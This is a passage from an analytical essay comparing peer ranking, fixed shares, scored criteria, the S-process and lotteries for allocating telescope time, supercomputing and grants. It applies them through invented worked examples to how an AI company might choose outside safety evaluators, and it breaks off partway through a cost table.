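The main weakness of distributed peer review is that applicants judge their own competitors. In the example with five applicants, B came second. Suppose B thinks A's proposal is the best but ranks it last and moves the others up. A's ranks become 4, 2, 1 and 1, and A's mean normalised rank rises from 0.08 to 0.33. B's score is still 0.17, so B wins the place.

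ALMA's rule of discarding each proposal's worst rank gives only limited protection against hostile ranking. In the example, the rule would discard the hostile 4 that B gave A, but it would then count A's second place, which it would have discarded if B had been honest. A and B would tie, so B would still gain by lying. The rule gives more protection to a proposal that everyone else ranks first, because only first places remain once the hostile rank is discarded. Few proposals are that popular. For 77% of ALMA proposals, the best and worst ranks are at least seven places apart.

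The size of the competition protects ALMA better. A reviewer sees ten proposals out of about 1,600, and on average only 1.3 of the ten would win high priority. Keeping one of those from winning would move the reviewer's own proposal up one place, which matters only if it is just below the cutoff. Reviewers don't know where the cutoff is, and one bad rank among ten may not be enough to sink a proposal. If many reviewers had tried this, applicants would probably have agreed with one another less often than panel members did before their meetings, but the two groups agreed about equally often.

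In a smaller competition, the organisers might look for a way to count votes that makes lying pointless. Alon, Fischer and colleagues (2009) showed in *Sum of Us* that this is harder than it sounds. They studied a simple version in which each applicant either supports another applicant or doesn't, and called a rule strategyproof if no one can improve their own chances by misreporting whom they support. Other work calls this impartial selection.

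The problem arises even with two applicants, Ana and Ben, and one place. If Ana supports Ben but he doesn't support her, any sensible rule must choose Ben, who has the only vote. If they support each other, the rule has to pick one of them, say Ana. Ben could then win by withdrawing his support, because he would have the only vote. If the rule picks Ben instead, Ana has the same reason to withdraw hers.

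Alon and colleagues proved that adding applicants does not solve this, as long as there are fewer places than applicants. Without a random element, no strategyproof rule can guarantee that the winners have even a small fixed fraction of the support of the most popular applicants. A rule that ignored the votes and chose the first names in the alphabet would be strategyproof but useless.

### Splitting the applicants into groups

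Alon and colleagues' solution is to split the applicants into groups at random and count only the votes from other groups. With two groups, members of Group 1 rank the proposals from Group 2, and vice versa. The organisers decide beforehand how many places each group will get. Someone in Group 1 can influence who wins in Group 2, but not how many places Group 1 gets or how its members are ranked, so reviewers gain nothing by ranking a good proposal last.

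The number of places for each group has to stay fixed. If the two groups competed for the same places and reviewers gave marks out of ten, members of Group 1 could improve their own chances by giving everyone in Group 2 low marks.

Splitting applicants into groups can shut out a strong applicant, because the best may land in the same group. Suppose eight people compete for two places, and the organisers split them at random into two groups of four with one place each. The best applicant's group has three of the seven remaining positions, so the second-best has a 3/7 chance, or about 43%, of landing in it. The second-best then loses out to someone weaker in the other group, even if every reviewer is honest and right.

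The loss is proportionally much smaller when there are many places. If ALMA split 1,640 proposals into two equal groups and gave each group half of the 211 places, an average of about five deserving proposals, fewer than 3% of the 211, would miss out because the deserving proposals were unevenly divided between the groups. In the competition among eight, the average loss is 0.43 of two places, or 21%. Alon and colleagues proved a similar pattern for their random method. It guarantees that the winners will have, on average, at least a quarter of the greatest possible support, and the guarantee approaches 100% as the number of places grows. The proportional loss is therefore smallest in large competitions, where one dishonest reviewer could do little harm anyway.

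Splitting applicants into two groups also halves the number of people who can review each proposal, and it does not stop two friends in different groups from agreeing to rank each other first. Declarations of conflicts may prevent some of these deals, if applicants are honest about their friendships.

### Applying this to AI models

For small awards, distributed review would waste applicants' time. Under the earlier assumption, 2,000 applicants a month compete for 100 awards of $1,000 in credits. If each applicant spent half an hour on each of ten proposals, the reviews would take 10,000 hours in total. Each applicant would spend five hours for a 5% chance of $1,000, worth $50 on average. Telescope time is worth far more to the winner, and astronomers who are turned down usually cannot buy it elsewhere.

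Access to an unreleased model might justify that effort, but it would attract far fewer applicants. Imagine that 12 teams apply and that each has close ties with four of the others through joint papers, former colleagues or shared funding. That leaves seven teams that can fairly judge any given proposal. If the organisers also split the 12 into two groups to prevent strategic ranking, the average proposal has about 3.8 eligible reviewers, and the uncertainty in its average rank would be about 60% greater than with ten reviewers. Ignoring the ties would provide more reviewers, but some would be friends of the applicant and others direct rivals for the same place.

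Hiding names would also work less well, because most specialists could probably recognise a proposal from the team that built a particular test. And a company cannot ignore who the applicants are. STScI can give Hubble time to a stranger because its own staff operate the telescope, but a dishonest researcher could do real damage with a model whose safeguards have been reduced. As a compromise, reviewers could rank nameless proposals and the company could check only the winners. This would give the company a veto, which it could use against a critic unless it had to give a security reason.

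Keeping proposals secret is harder still. If an astronomer's proposal gives a competitor a good idea, the worst result is usually that the competitor publishes first. A proposal to test an AI model could describe a new way around its safeguards, or a method of getting its help with a biological weapon, and distributed review would send that description to ten other teams. Applicants could show their peers only the scientific question and send the dangerous details to a few vetted readers, but then the peers could not judge whether the method would work, which is a large part of a reviewer's job.

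If the model is secret, applicants could compete in advance on general topics, under a two-group arrangement like Social Science One's. This would also help with timing, since even ALMA's four months is far longer than most evaluators get. Gemini's monthly rounds suggest that applicants can review one another's proposals faster when there are fewer of them.

Peer ranking would also stop an AI company from choosing who examines it. The company has more credibility to gain from this than an observatory does, because what the researchers find could embarrass it. But ALMA has more than a thousand reviewers, whereas the company would be relying on a few teams, many of which know one another and want the same access.

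## Public computing and grant funds: shares, weights and lotteries

The US Department of Energy splits the time on its largest supercomputers by fixed percentages. Other public bodies and charities score applications against a list of criteria, estimate what each extra dollar would achieve, or draw lots when proposals are too close to separate. Such rules make it harder to favour a friend once the applications are in. But people still set the percentages, write the criteria, pick the judges or decide who enters the draw, and those choices can matter more than any single review.

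### Fixed shares of a supercomputer

The Department of Energy's most powerful computers for open research are Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, and Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Three programmes award the time on them. The figures in the table come from *2027 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar* (Berrill, Bykov and Ghadar, 2026) and the department's *Call for Proposals* for its mission programme.

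| Programme | Share of the time | Purpose | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE | Up to 60% | Very large projects in any field that could have a high impact and could not run elsewhere | A committee of the centres' managers, working from peer reviewers' rankings |
| Leadership Computing Challenge | 30% (10–30% in the latest call) | Research in the department's own areas, national emergencies, bringing in new users | The department's programme managers, after outside peer review |
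| Director's reserve | Up to 10% | Preparing and testing software, pilot projects, the centre's own goals | The centre's director |

The shares protect kinds of work that would do badly in a single competition. Reviewers looking for the best science might never choose a storm-surge calculation for army engineers, but the department provided time for one after Hurricane Katrina. The director's reserve serves newcomers as well as the centre. To win time from INCITE, a team should show that its software runs well on thousands of processors, which is hard to do without access to such a machine. The director can give it a small amount of time, at any point in the year, to run those tests. Newcomers to AI evaluation face the same problem. (Observatory directors also have time to award, but they often spend it on urgent or risky observations.)

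Competition for INCITE computing time is milder than competition for telescope time. For 2026, researchers requested 2.2 times the available time on Frontier and 1.8 times the available time on Aurora, and 75 of 142 proposals succeeded. The 109 reviewers judged 88% of the proposals worthy of support, so about 50 worthy proposals received no time. Reviewing takes four months, according to an INCITE announcement (2025).

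INCITE reviews proposals in stages rather than adding up weighted scores. Under its policy (INCITE, 2024), peer reviewers first identify the proposals with the highest potential impact, and technical staff then check whether each team is ready to use the machine, so excellent software can't make up for a low-impact idea. The managers can also consider other factors, such as bringing in underrepresented groups, and can award less time than an applicant requested so that more projects fit.

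Reviewers must declare conflicts of interest and stay out of discussions of the affected proposals. Rejected applicants receive the reviewers' reports, though not their rankings. They can appeal if the centre made a procedural or clerical error, but not because they disagree with the reviewers about the science. This is still far more than Anthropic offers people who apply for its safety credits.

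INCITE sets aside 10% of its time for researchers less than ten years past their doctorates who have not led an INCITE project before. In the 2026 round, 13 of 37 such applicants succeeded (35%), compared with 62 of the other 105 (59%), although renewals, which nearly always succeed, raise the second figure. Early-career projects received 16% of the time, well above the 10% minimum, so the guarantee may have made little difference that year.

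The drawback of fixed shares is that the standard for winning time can differ between programmes. Suppose a centre has 600 hours for open science and 300 for the Department of Energy's mission, and researchers request 1,800 and 360 hours respectively. Requests are then 3 times the hours available in the open programme but only 1.2 times in the mission programme, so a mediocre mission project would probably win time while good open projects lost. Shares in proportion to requests, like those of the Space Telescope Science Institute's panels, would avoid this, but the department accepts uneven standards to protect its mission.

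The percentages have also changed. Until 2009, INCITE had 80% of the time at the two centres (Helland, 2009, *ASCR Facility Allocation Policy*). The head of the department's Office of Science and the director of each centre controlled up to 10% each. After a review committee recommended a separate selection process for the department's own computing needs, the new policy allowed INCITE's share to range from 60% to 85%. It also had one official set the mission programme's percentage, with advice from the centres' directors.

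A decision like this can affect who gets computing time more than careful reviewing does. INCITE's 60% share of Frontier amounts to 37 million node-hours in 2026, where a node-hour is one hour on one of the machine's 9,856 computing units. If the share fell from 80% to 60% today, INCITE would lose about 12 million node-hours, enough for 15 projects of average size. Those projects would lose their time even if reviewers rated them as highly as before.

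### Scored criteria and donated credits

Like many funders, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot asks reviewers to judge every proposal against the same list of criteria. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched the pilot in 2024 to give American researchers computing time, data and AI models contributed by government agencies and companies. OpenAI pledged up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and the effects of AI on society, as FedScoop's *NSF launches NAIRR pilot* reported. That is as much as 1,000 of the awards OpenAI usually makes through its own programme.

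Researchers apply with a proposal of up to three pages. Michael and Middelkoop (2025), in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, explain that at least two reviewers read each one, with more for large or complicated requests. They consider:

- how well the project fits the pilot's focus areas
- whether the team is ready to start and likely to make progress soon
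- whether the technical approach is feasible
- why the project needs the pilot's resources
- the team's knowledge and experience
- whether the estimate of what it needs is justified.

Michael and Middelkoop give no weights for these criteria, but they make clear that the estimate matters a lot. They compare reviewing it to grading a maths problem and warn that applicants often fail to connect the amount they request to the work they describe. One of their sample answers requests credits for OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer questions on a public data website. It budgets for 50 million input tokens a month at $5 per million and 75 million output tokens at $15 per million. The total is given as $1,335 a month, or about $16,000 a year. (The correct monthly figure is $1,375.) OpenAI's $1 million would cover about 60 projects of that size for a year.

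Adding up scores can let an important project win even if it is nearly impossible, a problem that INCITE's order of review avoids. Suppose reviewers score two proposals out of five for importance and for feasibility, and one gets 5 and 1 while the other gets 3 and 2. The first wins by six points to five, but a minimum of 2 for feasibility would rule it out. For access to a model with reduced safeguards, a minimum standard of security makes more sense than points for security, because a strong research question does not make a leak less harmful.

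After the reviews, a committee matches the successful proposals to resources. If the requested resource is full, the committee can move the project to another one, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*. This works well when one set of processors can replace another, but helps much less when a researcher wants to study a particular company's model.

Donors can influence the process at several points, even though they do not run the peer review:

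| Stage | What the donor can do |
|---|---|
| Before applications | Limit the gift to certain topics or numbers of projects |
| Matching | Send a representative to the committee, as every provider of a resource does |
| Requests for more | Approve or refuse them at its own discretion |
| Closer collaborations | Offer special partnerships, with their own expectations and review timetables |

Anthropic offered access to Claude for ten researchers working on climate change, according to NSF. A safety researcher would not have qualified for that donation, even with an excellent proposal. Donors may also stop giving. In September 2025, Michael and Middelkoop listed the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Nvidia as "on pause".

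Applicants who want only government resources can ask to hide their proposals from the companies, but those who need OpenAI credits cannot. A researcher who needs those credits for a study that might embarrass OpenAI would have to show the company the proposal. A company representative would also sit on the committee that matches the proposal to a resource, though it is unclear whether that representative could block the project. Still, outside reviewers would have assessed the proposal first, and the company would have to object in front of other people, which is harder than ignoring an application.

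The pilot has supported more than 600 research projects. The Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* lists studies of language-model safety among them. The total covers every kind of resource and leaves out rejected proposals, so readers cannot use it to work out the acceptance rate or how many projects received OpenAI credits. The pilot does publish each winner's name, project summary and resources, so outsiders can see whom it chose, which they cannot do for the companies' own credit programmes.

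The focus areas show how much power the people who write the criteria have. According to the NAIRR Pilot, its first call for proposals emphasised safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including testing models and making them resistant to attack. By September 2025, interpretability, security and trust shared one of six focus areas with AI methods for scientific discovery. The others included automation, simulations and workforce training. The same safety proposal could therefore have fit the priorities better in 2024 than in 2025, even with the same two reviewers.

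### What the next dollar is worth

A score ranks applicants but does not show how much money each should get. The first $10,000 might pay for an essential experiment and the next $10,000 for a slightly better version of it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a charity that supports work on global catastrophic risks, asks its advisers to quantify this difference. The fund distributed about $34 million in 2025, 86% of it to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

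The Survival and Flourishing Fund calls its method the S-process. Advisers, called recommenders, each draw a curve for every applicant showing the value of the next dollar as the grant grows. They then discuss the applications and can revise their curves. The funders draw curves for the recommenders, showing how much they value letting each one direct the next dollar (*SFF-2021-H2 S-process recommendations announcement*). Software uses all the curves to simulate how the money would be divided.

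The following example simplifies this to two recommenders, Rosa and Sam, who take turns awarding $10,000 from a total of $60,000. On each turn, the recommender chooses the applicant for whom they think the next $10,000 would do the most good. The numbers show how much each recommender values an applicant's first, second and third $10,000, whoever awards it.

| Applicant | Rosa's values | Sam's values |
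|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 8, 6 | 4, 3, 2 |
| B | 5, 4, 3 | 5, 4, 3 |
| C | 0, 0, 0 | 9, 6, 3 |

Rosa goes first and gives $10,000 to A, which she values at 10. Sam gives $10,000 to C, which he values at 9. On their second turns they make the same choices, which Rosa now values at 8 and Sam at 6. Rosa then gives A its third $10,000, because she values that at 6 and B's first $10,000 at 5. Sam gives his last $10,000 to B, because he values that at 5 and a third $10,000 for C at 3. A ends up with $30,000, B with $10,000 and C with $20,000.

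Averaging the two sets of values would give a different result. The six highest averages are 7, 5.5 and 4 for A, 5 and 4 for B, and 4.5 for C. C would get only $10,000, because Rosa sees no value in it, while B would get $20,000 without being anyone's favourite. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* says the S-process is designed to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone rather likes.

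Giving each recommender separate turns also removes one reason to exaggerate. If Sam multiplied all his values by ten, he would still make the same choices. Under averaging, doing so would raise C's grant to $20,000 and cut A's to $20,000. But with separate turns, if Rosa and Sam both like an applicant, each may hold back and hope that the other pays. Discussing the applications could reveal that they are holding back, or it could help them coordinate it.

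The grants also depend on how much the funder trusts each recommender. If it gave Sam four of the six turns, all three applicants would get $20,000, even though Rosa's and Sam's opinions of them had not changed. When choosing recommenders, the organisers aim for a variety of views and a mix of new and returning people. The funders can also make grants that the S-process did not recommend.

According to one participant, recommenders declare conflicts of interest before their first meeting, and the group votes on those conflicts. A recommender with a conflict can answer questions about the applicant but otherwise stays out of the discussion and cannot fund the application. The participant thought this restriction did less damage than one might expect, because another enthusiastic recommender can often take their place.

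This works only if another recommender is also enthusiastic about the applicant. If Sam has a conflict of interest with C, nobody in the example will fund C. Sam's two turns go to B instead, leaving A and B with $30,000 each and C with nothing. In a small field, the only recommender who understands an applicant's work may also have worked with the applicant. The rule also relies on recommenders declaring their conflicts honestly.

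This method could help a critic of an AI company, who would need only one recommender's support. But using it alone for safeguard-reduced models would be dangerous, because one careless recommender could admit a researcher whom all the others considered a security risk. The others would need a way to object.

### Drawing lots near the cutoff

When reviewers cannot tell which of two proposals is better, a funder can choose between them at random. The Swiss National Science Foundation, Switzerland's main public research funder, does this when the money runs out partway through a group of equally good proposals. Matthias Egger, then its president, argued that in such cases "bias often creeps in", as quoted in *Swiss funder draws lots to make grant decisions* (2021).

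*Funding by lottery* describes several ways to run a partial lottery. A tie-breaking lottery, which SNSF and funders in Britain, Norway and Ireland have used, affects only proposals at the cutoff. In a fundable-pool lottery, every proposal that meets a quality standard enters the draw. Some funders let a few outstanding proposals bypass the draw and draw lots among the rest.

SNSF tested drawing lots from 2018 to 2020 in a scheme that sends young researchers abroad, then allowed it in all its schemes, as Research Professional News reported. In March 2021 it first drew lots in its main project funding for mathematics, natural sciences and engineering. The draw affected 9 of 278 proposals, or about 3%, according to SNSF's *Drawing lots as a tie-breaker*. SNSF concluded from its trial that people generally accepted the decisions. This is encouraging, but it does not show that the draw reduced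 bias or improved research.

Limiting the draw to exact ties may be too narrow, because peer reviewers often disagree about proposals close to the cutoff. In *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021) proposed a Bayesian ranking, which estimates a range of plausible positions for each proposal instead of a single rank. If there is money for 20 proposals, one that probably ranks between 2nd and 9th should get a grant, but one that could rank anywhere from 15th to 26th might belong in the draw. The team included two SNSF employees and Egger, so they were not neutral judges of the idea. SNSF introduced the ranking alongside the lottery in 2022, according to the Center for Reproducible Science's *Rethinking the research funding allocation process*.

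A small example shows how a draw limits favouritism. A panel has five grants to award. Three proposals are clearly the best, and four others tie for the last two grants. One of the four comes from a friend of a panel member. If the panel settles the tie by discussion, a persuasive member might make the friend's success almost certain. In a fair draw, the friend has the same chance as the other three:

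chance of a grant = grants left / proposals in the draw = 2/4 = 50%

The panel member could still cheat earlier, when scoring the proposals. If the friend's proposal deserved to finish just below the tied group, a slightly generous score might lift it into the draw, where it would have a 40% chance of a grant. Without a draw, the same score followed by a good speech might have won the grant outright. To guarantee a grant now, the panel member would have to push the proposal into the top three, and colleagues would be more likely to notice such a large exaggeration.

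SNSF makes this a little harder still by separating scoring from funding decisions. According to SNSF's *Evaluation enhanced and standardised*, panels evaluate the proposals, and the foundation's National Research Council then sets the cutoff based on the money available. A panel member who wants to help a friend may not know exactly what score the friend's proposal needs.

In exchange, the funder gives up whatever further discussion could have revealed. Suppose that two proposals compete for one grant and that the better one is worth *d* more than the other. If more discussion would identify it with probability *q*, the average loss from drawing lots instead is

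loss = (q − 1/2) × d

Suppose two proposals are worth 10 and 8, and discussion would find the better one 60% of the time. A draw would pick it 50% of the time, so the draw loses 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 on average, about 2% of the better proposal's value. That could easily be less than the value of the time another meeting would take. If the proposals are worth 10 and 2 and discussion would be right 90% of the time, the loss is 0.4 × 8 = 3.2. A draw therefore loses little when proposals are nearly equal or hard to tell apart, but it loses a lot if the funder sets a low entry standard and leaves the rest to chance.

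A lottery also harms unlucky applicants. Someone who enters three draws with a 50% chance of winning each has a one in eight chance of losing all three. That may be easier to accept than three rejections by a panel, since losing a draw doesn't reflect on the work, but it can still end a career that depends on the next grant. A funder could give extra weight to applicants who lost earlier draws, though this would reward people for applying often.

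Lotteries also make it easier to learn whether funding worked. Winners of an ordinary competition may do better later because they were better to begin with. Among proposals in the same draw, only chance separates the winners from the losers, so a large difference in their later results is probably due to the grant. With nine proposals in a round, SNSF would need many years of draws to learn much. A company that gives out hundreds of small awards by lottery could learn faster if it also followed up with the losers.

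The University of Groningen's *Using lotteries to allocate research funding* makes clear that the Swiss method was never meant to replace peer review with chance. In the 2021 round, ordinary review decided about 97% of the outcomes, and the lottery could not correct any bias in those decisions. An AI company that drew lots among qualified evaluators could not pass over a critic in the draw, especially if outsiders watched it, but it could keep the critic out of the draw if it decided who was qualified.

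## The same three places allocated by each method

Suppose a company offers outside safety researchers three places to work with an unreleased model whose safeguards it has reduced. Eight teams apply. The numbers in this example are invented, and different ones could make any of the methods look better or worse.

Three outside researchers, Lena, Marc and Nina, read the proposals and rank them from 1 (best) to 8. The company's security staff give each team a mark out of ten for how well it could protect the model. Each proposal also gets a mark for how neglected its question is, where ten means almost nobody else is studying it. The company's research staff estimate how useful each project would be to them.

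| Team | Lena's rank | Marc's rank | Nina's rank | Security | Neglectedness | Usefulness to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Birch | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Cedar | 2 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Elm | 5 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Fir | 4 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Hazel | 6 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Oak | 8 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 3 | 9 |
| Pine | 7 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 10 | 2 |

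Eight applicants would be a plausible number for a place like this. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the head of the nonprofit Fathom estimates that there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a wider count, found 67 organisations doing technical safety research, some inside AI companies, with about 600 full-time staff, an average of nine each. The staff numbers are guesses based largely on websites and LinkedIn, and one reader suggested the true total could be up to twice as high.

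### Three lists of winners

Under peer-review ranking, Ash (2.00), Birch (2.67) and Cedar (3.00) get the places because they have the lowest mean ranks. Elm narrowly misses a place with 3.33.

That gap is too small to mean much. Lena, Marc and Nina agree on which of two proposals is better 74% of the time, whereas the ALMA telescope's reviewers agreed only 56–57% of the time. If these three disagreed as much as ALMA's reviewers, the difference between two teams' mean ranks would be uncertain by about 1.7 places. The top four teams' mean ranks are all within 1.33 places of one another, so drawing lots among them would be reasonable.

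For the weighting scheme, suppose that the reviewers' opinion counts for 50%, security for 30% and neglectedness for 20%. The mean rank first has to become a score out of ten:

peer score = 10 × (8 − mean rank)/7

Ash's peer score is 10 × 6/7 = 8.57, so its total is 0.5 × 8.57 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 7 = 6.89. The next table gives every team's total under these weights and two other sets. The winners are in bold.

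| Team | Mean rank | 50% peers, 30% security, 20% neglectedness | 55% peers, 30% security, 15% neglectedness | 40% peers, 40% security, 20% neglectedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | **2.00** | **6.89** | **6.96** | 6.43 |
| Birch | **2.67** | 6.61 | **6.89** | 6.65 |
| Cedar | **3.00** | **7.27** | **7.23** | **7.26** |
| Elm | 3.33 | 6.63 | 6.67 | **6.67** |
| Fir | 4.33 | **6.72** | 6.63 | **7.10** |
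| Hazel | 6.00 | 5.63 | 5.32 | 6.14 |
| Oak | 7.00 | 4.31 | 4.24 | 5.17 |
| Pine | 7.67 | 3.74 | 3.26 | 4.19 |

With the original weights, Cedar, Ash and Fir win. Birch loses its place because many other people already study its question. If five percentage points of weight move from neglectedness to the reviewers' opinion, Birch rises from fifth to third and Fir drops out. If ten percentage points move from the reviewers' opinion to security instead, Ash loses its place to Elm, which scores 0.02 points more than Birch.

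All three sets of weights sound sensible, and few people could explain why neglectedness should count for 20% and not 15%. Someone who already knew the scores could therefore choose the winners by choosing the weights. Fixing the weights before applications arrive would make this harder, though in a small field the company may be able to guess who will apply and how they will score.

Company staff don't have to follow any of these numbers. Suppose they choose the three most useful projects, which are Oak's, Hazel's and Cedar's. The reviewers placed Oak seventh and Hazel sixth, but the staff may still have chosen well. They may know that the company has no other way to do Oak's tests, and Hazel's question is one of the most neglected. But they may also be choosing work that saves the company money and does little for anyone else.

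Cedar is the only team that wins under all three methods.

### One place instead of three

If the company has only one place, oversubscription rises from 2.7 to 8 and each method produces a different winner. Ash has the best mean rank, Cedar has the highest weighted score and Oak is the most useful to the company.

Lena ranks Ash first, Marc ranks Birch first and Nina ranks Elm first. Ash wins because nobody ranks it below third. This is a good reason to admit Ash if the company mainly wants to avoid a poor project, but not if it wants an unusual idea that one expert thinks is brilliant.

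Cedar's win also depends on the weights. If the reviewers' opinion counted for 60%, and security and neglectedness for 20% each, Ash would beat Cedar by 7.34 to 7.29. Both would still have been admitted, since there were three places, so the 0.05 difference between them would not have affected whether either got in.

### Only one reviewer may read the proposals

Suppose the company again has three places, but is so worried about leaks that it lets only one outsider read the proposals. Who gets the places then depends on who that outsider is.

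| Only reviewer | Winners by peer ranking | Winners by weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| Lena | Ash, Cedar, Birch | Cedar, Ash, Fir |
| Marc | Birch, Ash, Fir | Birch, Fir, Ash |
| Nina | Elm, Cedar, Ash | Elm, Cedar, Hazel |

Six of the eight teams appear in the table. The weighting scheme doesn't make the result steadier, because half of each team's score now comes from one person. Hazel wins a place if Nina is the reviewer, although its mean rank across all three reviewers is only sixth.

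A company that wanted to keep Cedar out could choose Marc as the reviewer, without changing his ranking or the weights. It would have to know roughly what he thought, but specialists in a small field often know one another's opinions. Choosing the reviewer at random from those who could be trusted with the secret would prevent this, but would not make one opinion as reliable as three.

Staff choice gives the same result as before, because the staff already know about the model. Secrecy therefore makes staff choice more attractive to the company, even when it does not want to favour anyone.

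### Nina works with Elm

Suppose instead that all three reviewers can read the proposals, but Nina has a joint project with Elm. She could step aside from judging the whole competition, or only from judging Elm.

If Nina withdraws completely, Ash and Birch still win, but Cedar and Fir tie for the last place, each with a mean rank of 3.5 from Lena and Marc. Cedar had a place before and now has to draw lots for it, although Cedar has nothing to do with Nina's conflict of interest.

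It is better for Nina to rank the other seven teams and leave Elm to Lena and Marc. Her ranks then run from 1 to 7 while theirs still run from 1 to 8, so the organisers must convert all the ranks to a common scale, as they would for telescope proposals. On that scale, where 0 is best, Cedar's mean rank is 0.24, Fir's is 0.46 and Elm's is 0.50. Ash, Birch and Cedar win, as they did originally.

Nina already ranks Elm first. If she hides the conflict, she can also move Cedar from second to last, which worsens Cedar's mean rank to 5.00. Elm's is still 3.33, so Elm takes the third place. Ignoring each team's worst rank, as ALMA does, would not stop her, because Cedar would keep a 2 and a 5 (mean 3.50) and Elm a 4 and a 1 (mean 2.50).

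The same lie has a different effect under the weighting scheme. Cedar falls from first place to sixth, but Birch gets the place this frees and Elm is still left out. Nina has hurt a good team without helping her friends. She might not have foreseen this, since she may not know the other scores.

How likely is a reviewer like Nina? A critic of the evaluators, Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, points out that one METR board member used to be a founding adviser to Transluce. METR also lists Ryan Greenblatt among its technical staff, and he proposed the idea of "pseudo-employees" while at Redwood Research. Shared funders create further ties. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* mapped 519 evaluations cited in 75 reports that AI companies had published about their models, and found that outside evaluators' money came from a small group of recurring sources.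 (Companies did 68% of the evaluations themselves.)

Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on both nuclear safety and AI evaluations, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have met during their careers. Excusing reviewers from proposals where their ties matter is therefore more practical than excluding everyone with a tie.

A rule that covers only financial interests would not cover Nina, who may have no financial interest in Elm, only a colleague there whom she would like to help. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) bars staff with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the evaluators' own standard, AEF-1, is too lenient about ties to family, friends and colleagues. Both rules concern ties between evaluators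 and the companies they assess, but a competition for access would also need to cover ties between reviewers and applicants.

### Cedar becomes a critic

In the original example, the company rates Cedar's usefulness at 7. Suppose Cedar now plans to check whether the company's public claims about its safeguards are true, and the company cuts that rating to 1, the lowest of the eight. Cedar's ranks and other scores stay the same.

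Cedar still gets a place under peer ranking and the weighting scheme. When staff choose the projects that would help them most, Birch replaces it, even if nobody on the staff dislikes Cedar or knows that it is a critic.

The company could get the same result from a formula. Suppose it adds usefulness with a weight of 20% and reduces each of the other weights by a fifth, so that the reviewers' opinion counts for 40%, security for 24% and neglectedness for 16%. Cedar drops from first place to fifth, and Ash, Birch and Elm win. If Cedar's usefulness were still 7, it would finish first under this formula too. The new criterion keeps out the one team checking the company's claims, yet most applicants would find it reasonable if it were called "value to the company's safety work".

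Cedar might anticipate this and choose a gentler question before it applies. Even a well-established evaluator can feel this pressure. METR says in a footnote to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good working relationships with companies affected how it designed the assessment and how hard it resisted redactions. It says it also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR was unusually frank in disclosing this, and it stands by its conclusions. But if Cedar changed its proposal before applying, there would be no rejected project to find, and the company might never know that it had discouraged one.

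### Two mixed rules

Ash wins a place under peer ranking and under the original weights despite a security score of 4, which is probably too low for access to a model with reduced safeguards.

One mixed rule sets a security threshold and then ranks the teams that meet it. With a threshold of 6, Ash and Pine are excluded, and the three best-ranked teams left are Birch, Cedar and Elm. Any whole-number threshold from 5 to 7 gives the same winners. A threshold of 8 would also exclude Cedar and Elm, and the places would go to Birch, Fir and Hazel. A company could therefore exclude a critic by setting the threshold higher than necessary. To guard against this, it should set the threshold before it knows who has applied and explain what each requirement protects against.

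Another mixed rule gives two places to the best-ranked teams and lets staff choose the third. Ash and Birch win by rank, and the staff choose Oak. The company gets the project it most wants, but Cedar gets no place despite ranking third. The staff should choose before they see the ranking. Otherwise, if their favourite had won a place by rank, they could use the reserved place for their second favourite.

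The next table shows the winners under each of the five rules. Unless stated otherwise, there are three places and three honest reviewers. The weighted score uses the original weights, and the threshold is 6.

| Condition | Peer ranking | Weighted score | Staff choice | Threshold, then peer ranking | Two by peer ranking, one by staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | Ash, Birch, Cedar | Cedar, Ash, Fir | Oak, Hazel, Cedar | Birch, Cedar, Elm | Ash, Birch, Oak |
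| One place | Ash | Cedar | Oak | Birch | Ash or Oak |
| Marc is the only reviewer | Birch, Ash, Fir | Birch, Fir, Ash | Oak, Hazel, Cedar | Birch, Fir, Elm | Birch, Ash, Oak |
| Nina ranks Cedar last | Ash, Birch, Elm | Ash, Fir, Birch | Oak, Hazel, Cedar | Birch, Elm, Fir | Ash, Birch, Oak |
| Cedar becomes a critic | Ash, Birch, Cedar | Cedar, Ash, Fir | Oak, Hazel, Birch | Birch, Cedar, Elm | Ash, Birch, Oak |

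With only one place, the company cannot reserve a place for staff and also hold a competition. It has to decide who controls that place, so the mixed rule becomes one of the methods it was meant to combine.

Nina's lie is pointless under the threshold rule, because Elm wins a place anyway once Ash is out. She might still lie, since she would not know that Ash had failed unless the company told her. Cedar would lose its place to Fir.

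The two mixed rules can also be combined. If every team must score at least 6 for security, two places go by rank and staff choose the third, the winners are Birch, Cedar and Oak. All three can protect the model, the staff get their favourite project, and Cedar keeps its place even after it becomes a critic. The result is attractive, but it depends on Cedar ranking in the top two of the teams that pass. If Elm had ranked just above Cedar, Cedar would have come third and lost its place to the staff's choice.

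### Time, cost and checking

A few more invented figures allow a comparison of the time these rules take. A reviewer spends two hours on each proposal, a security check takes six hours per team, and scoring neglectedness takes one hour per proposal. When staff choose, two of them each spend half an hour on every proposal they consider, and the company then runs security checks on the chosen teams. Peer ranking on its own includes no security check, so the comparison understates the time it needs.

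| Rule | Hours of work | Working days | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer ranking | 48 | 8 | Whether the winners had the best mean ranks |
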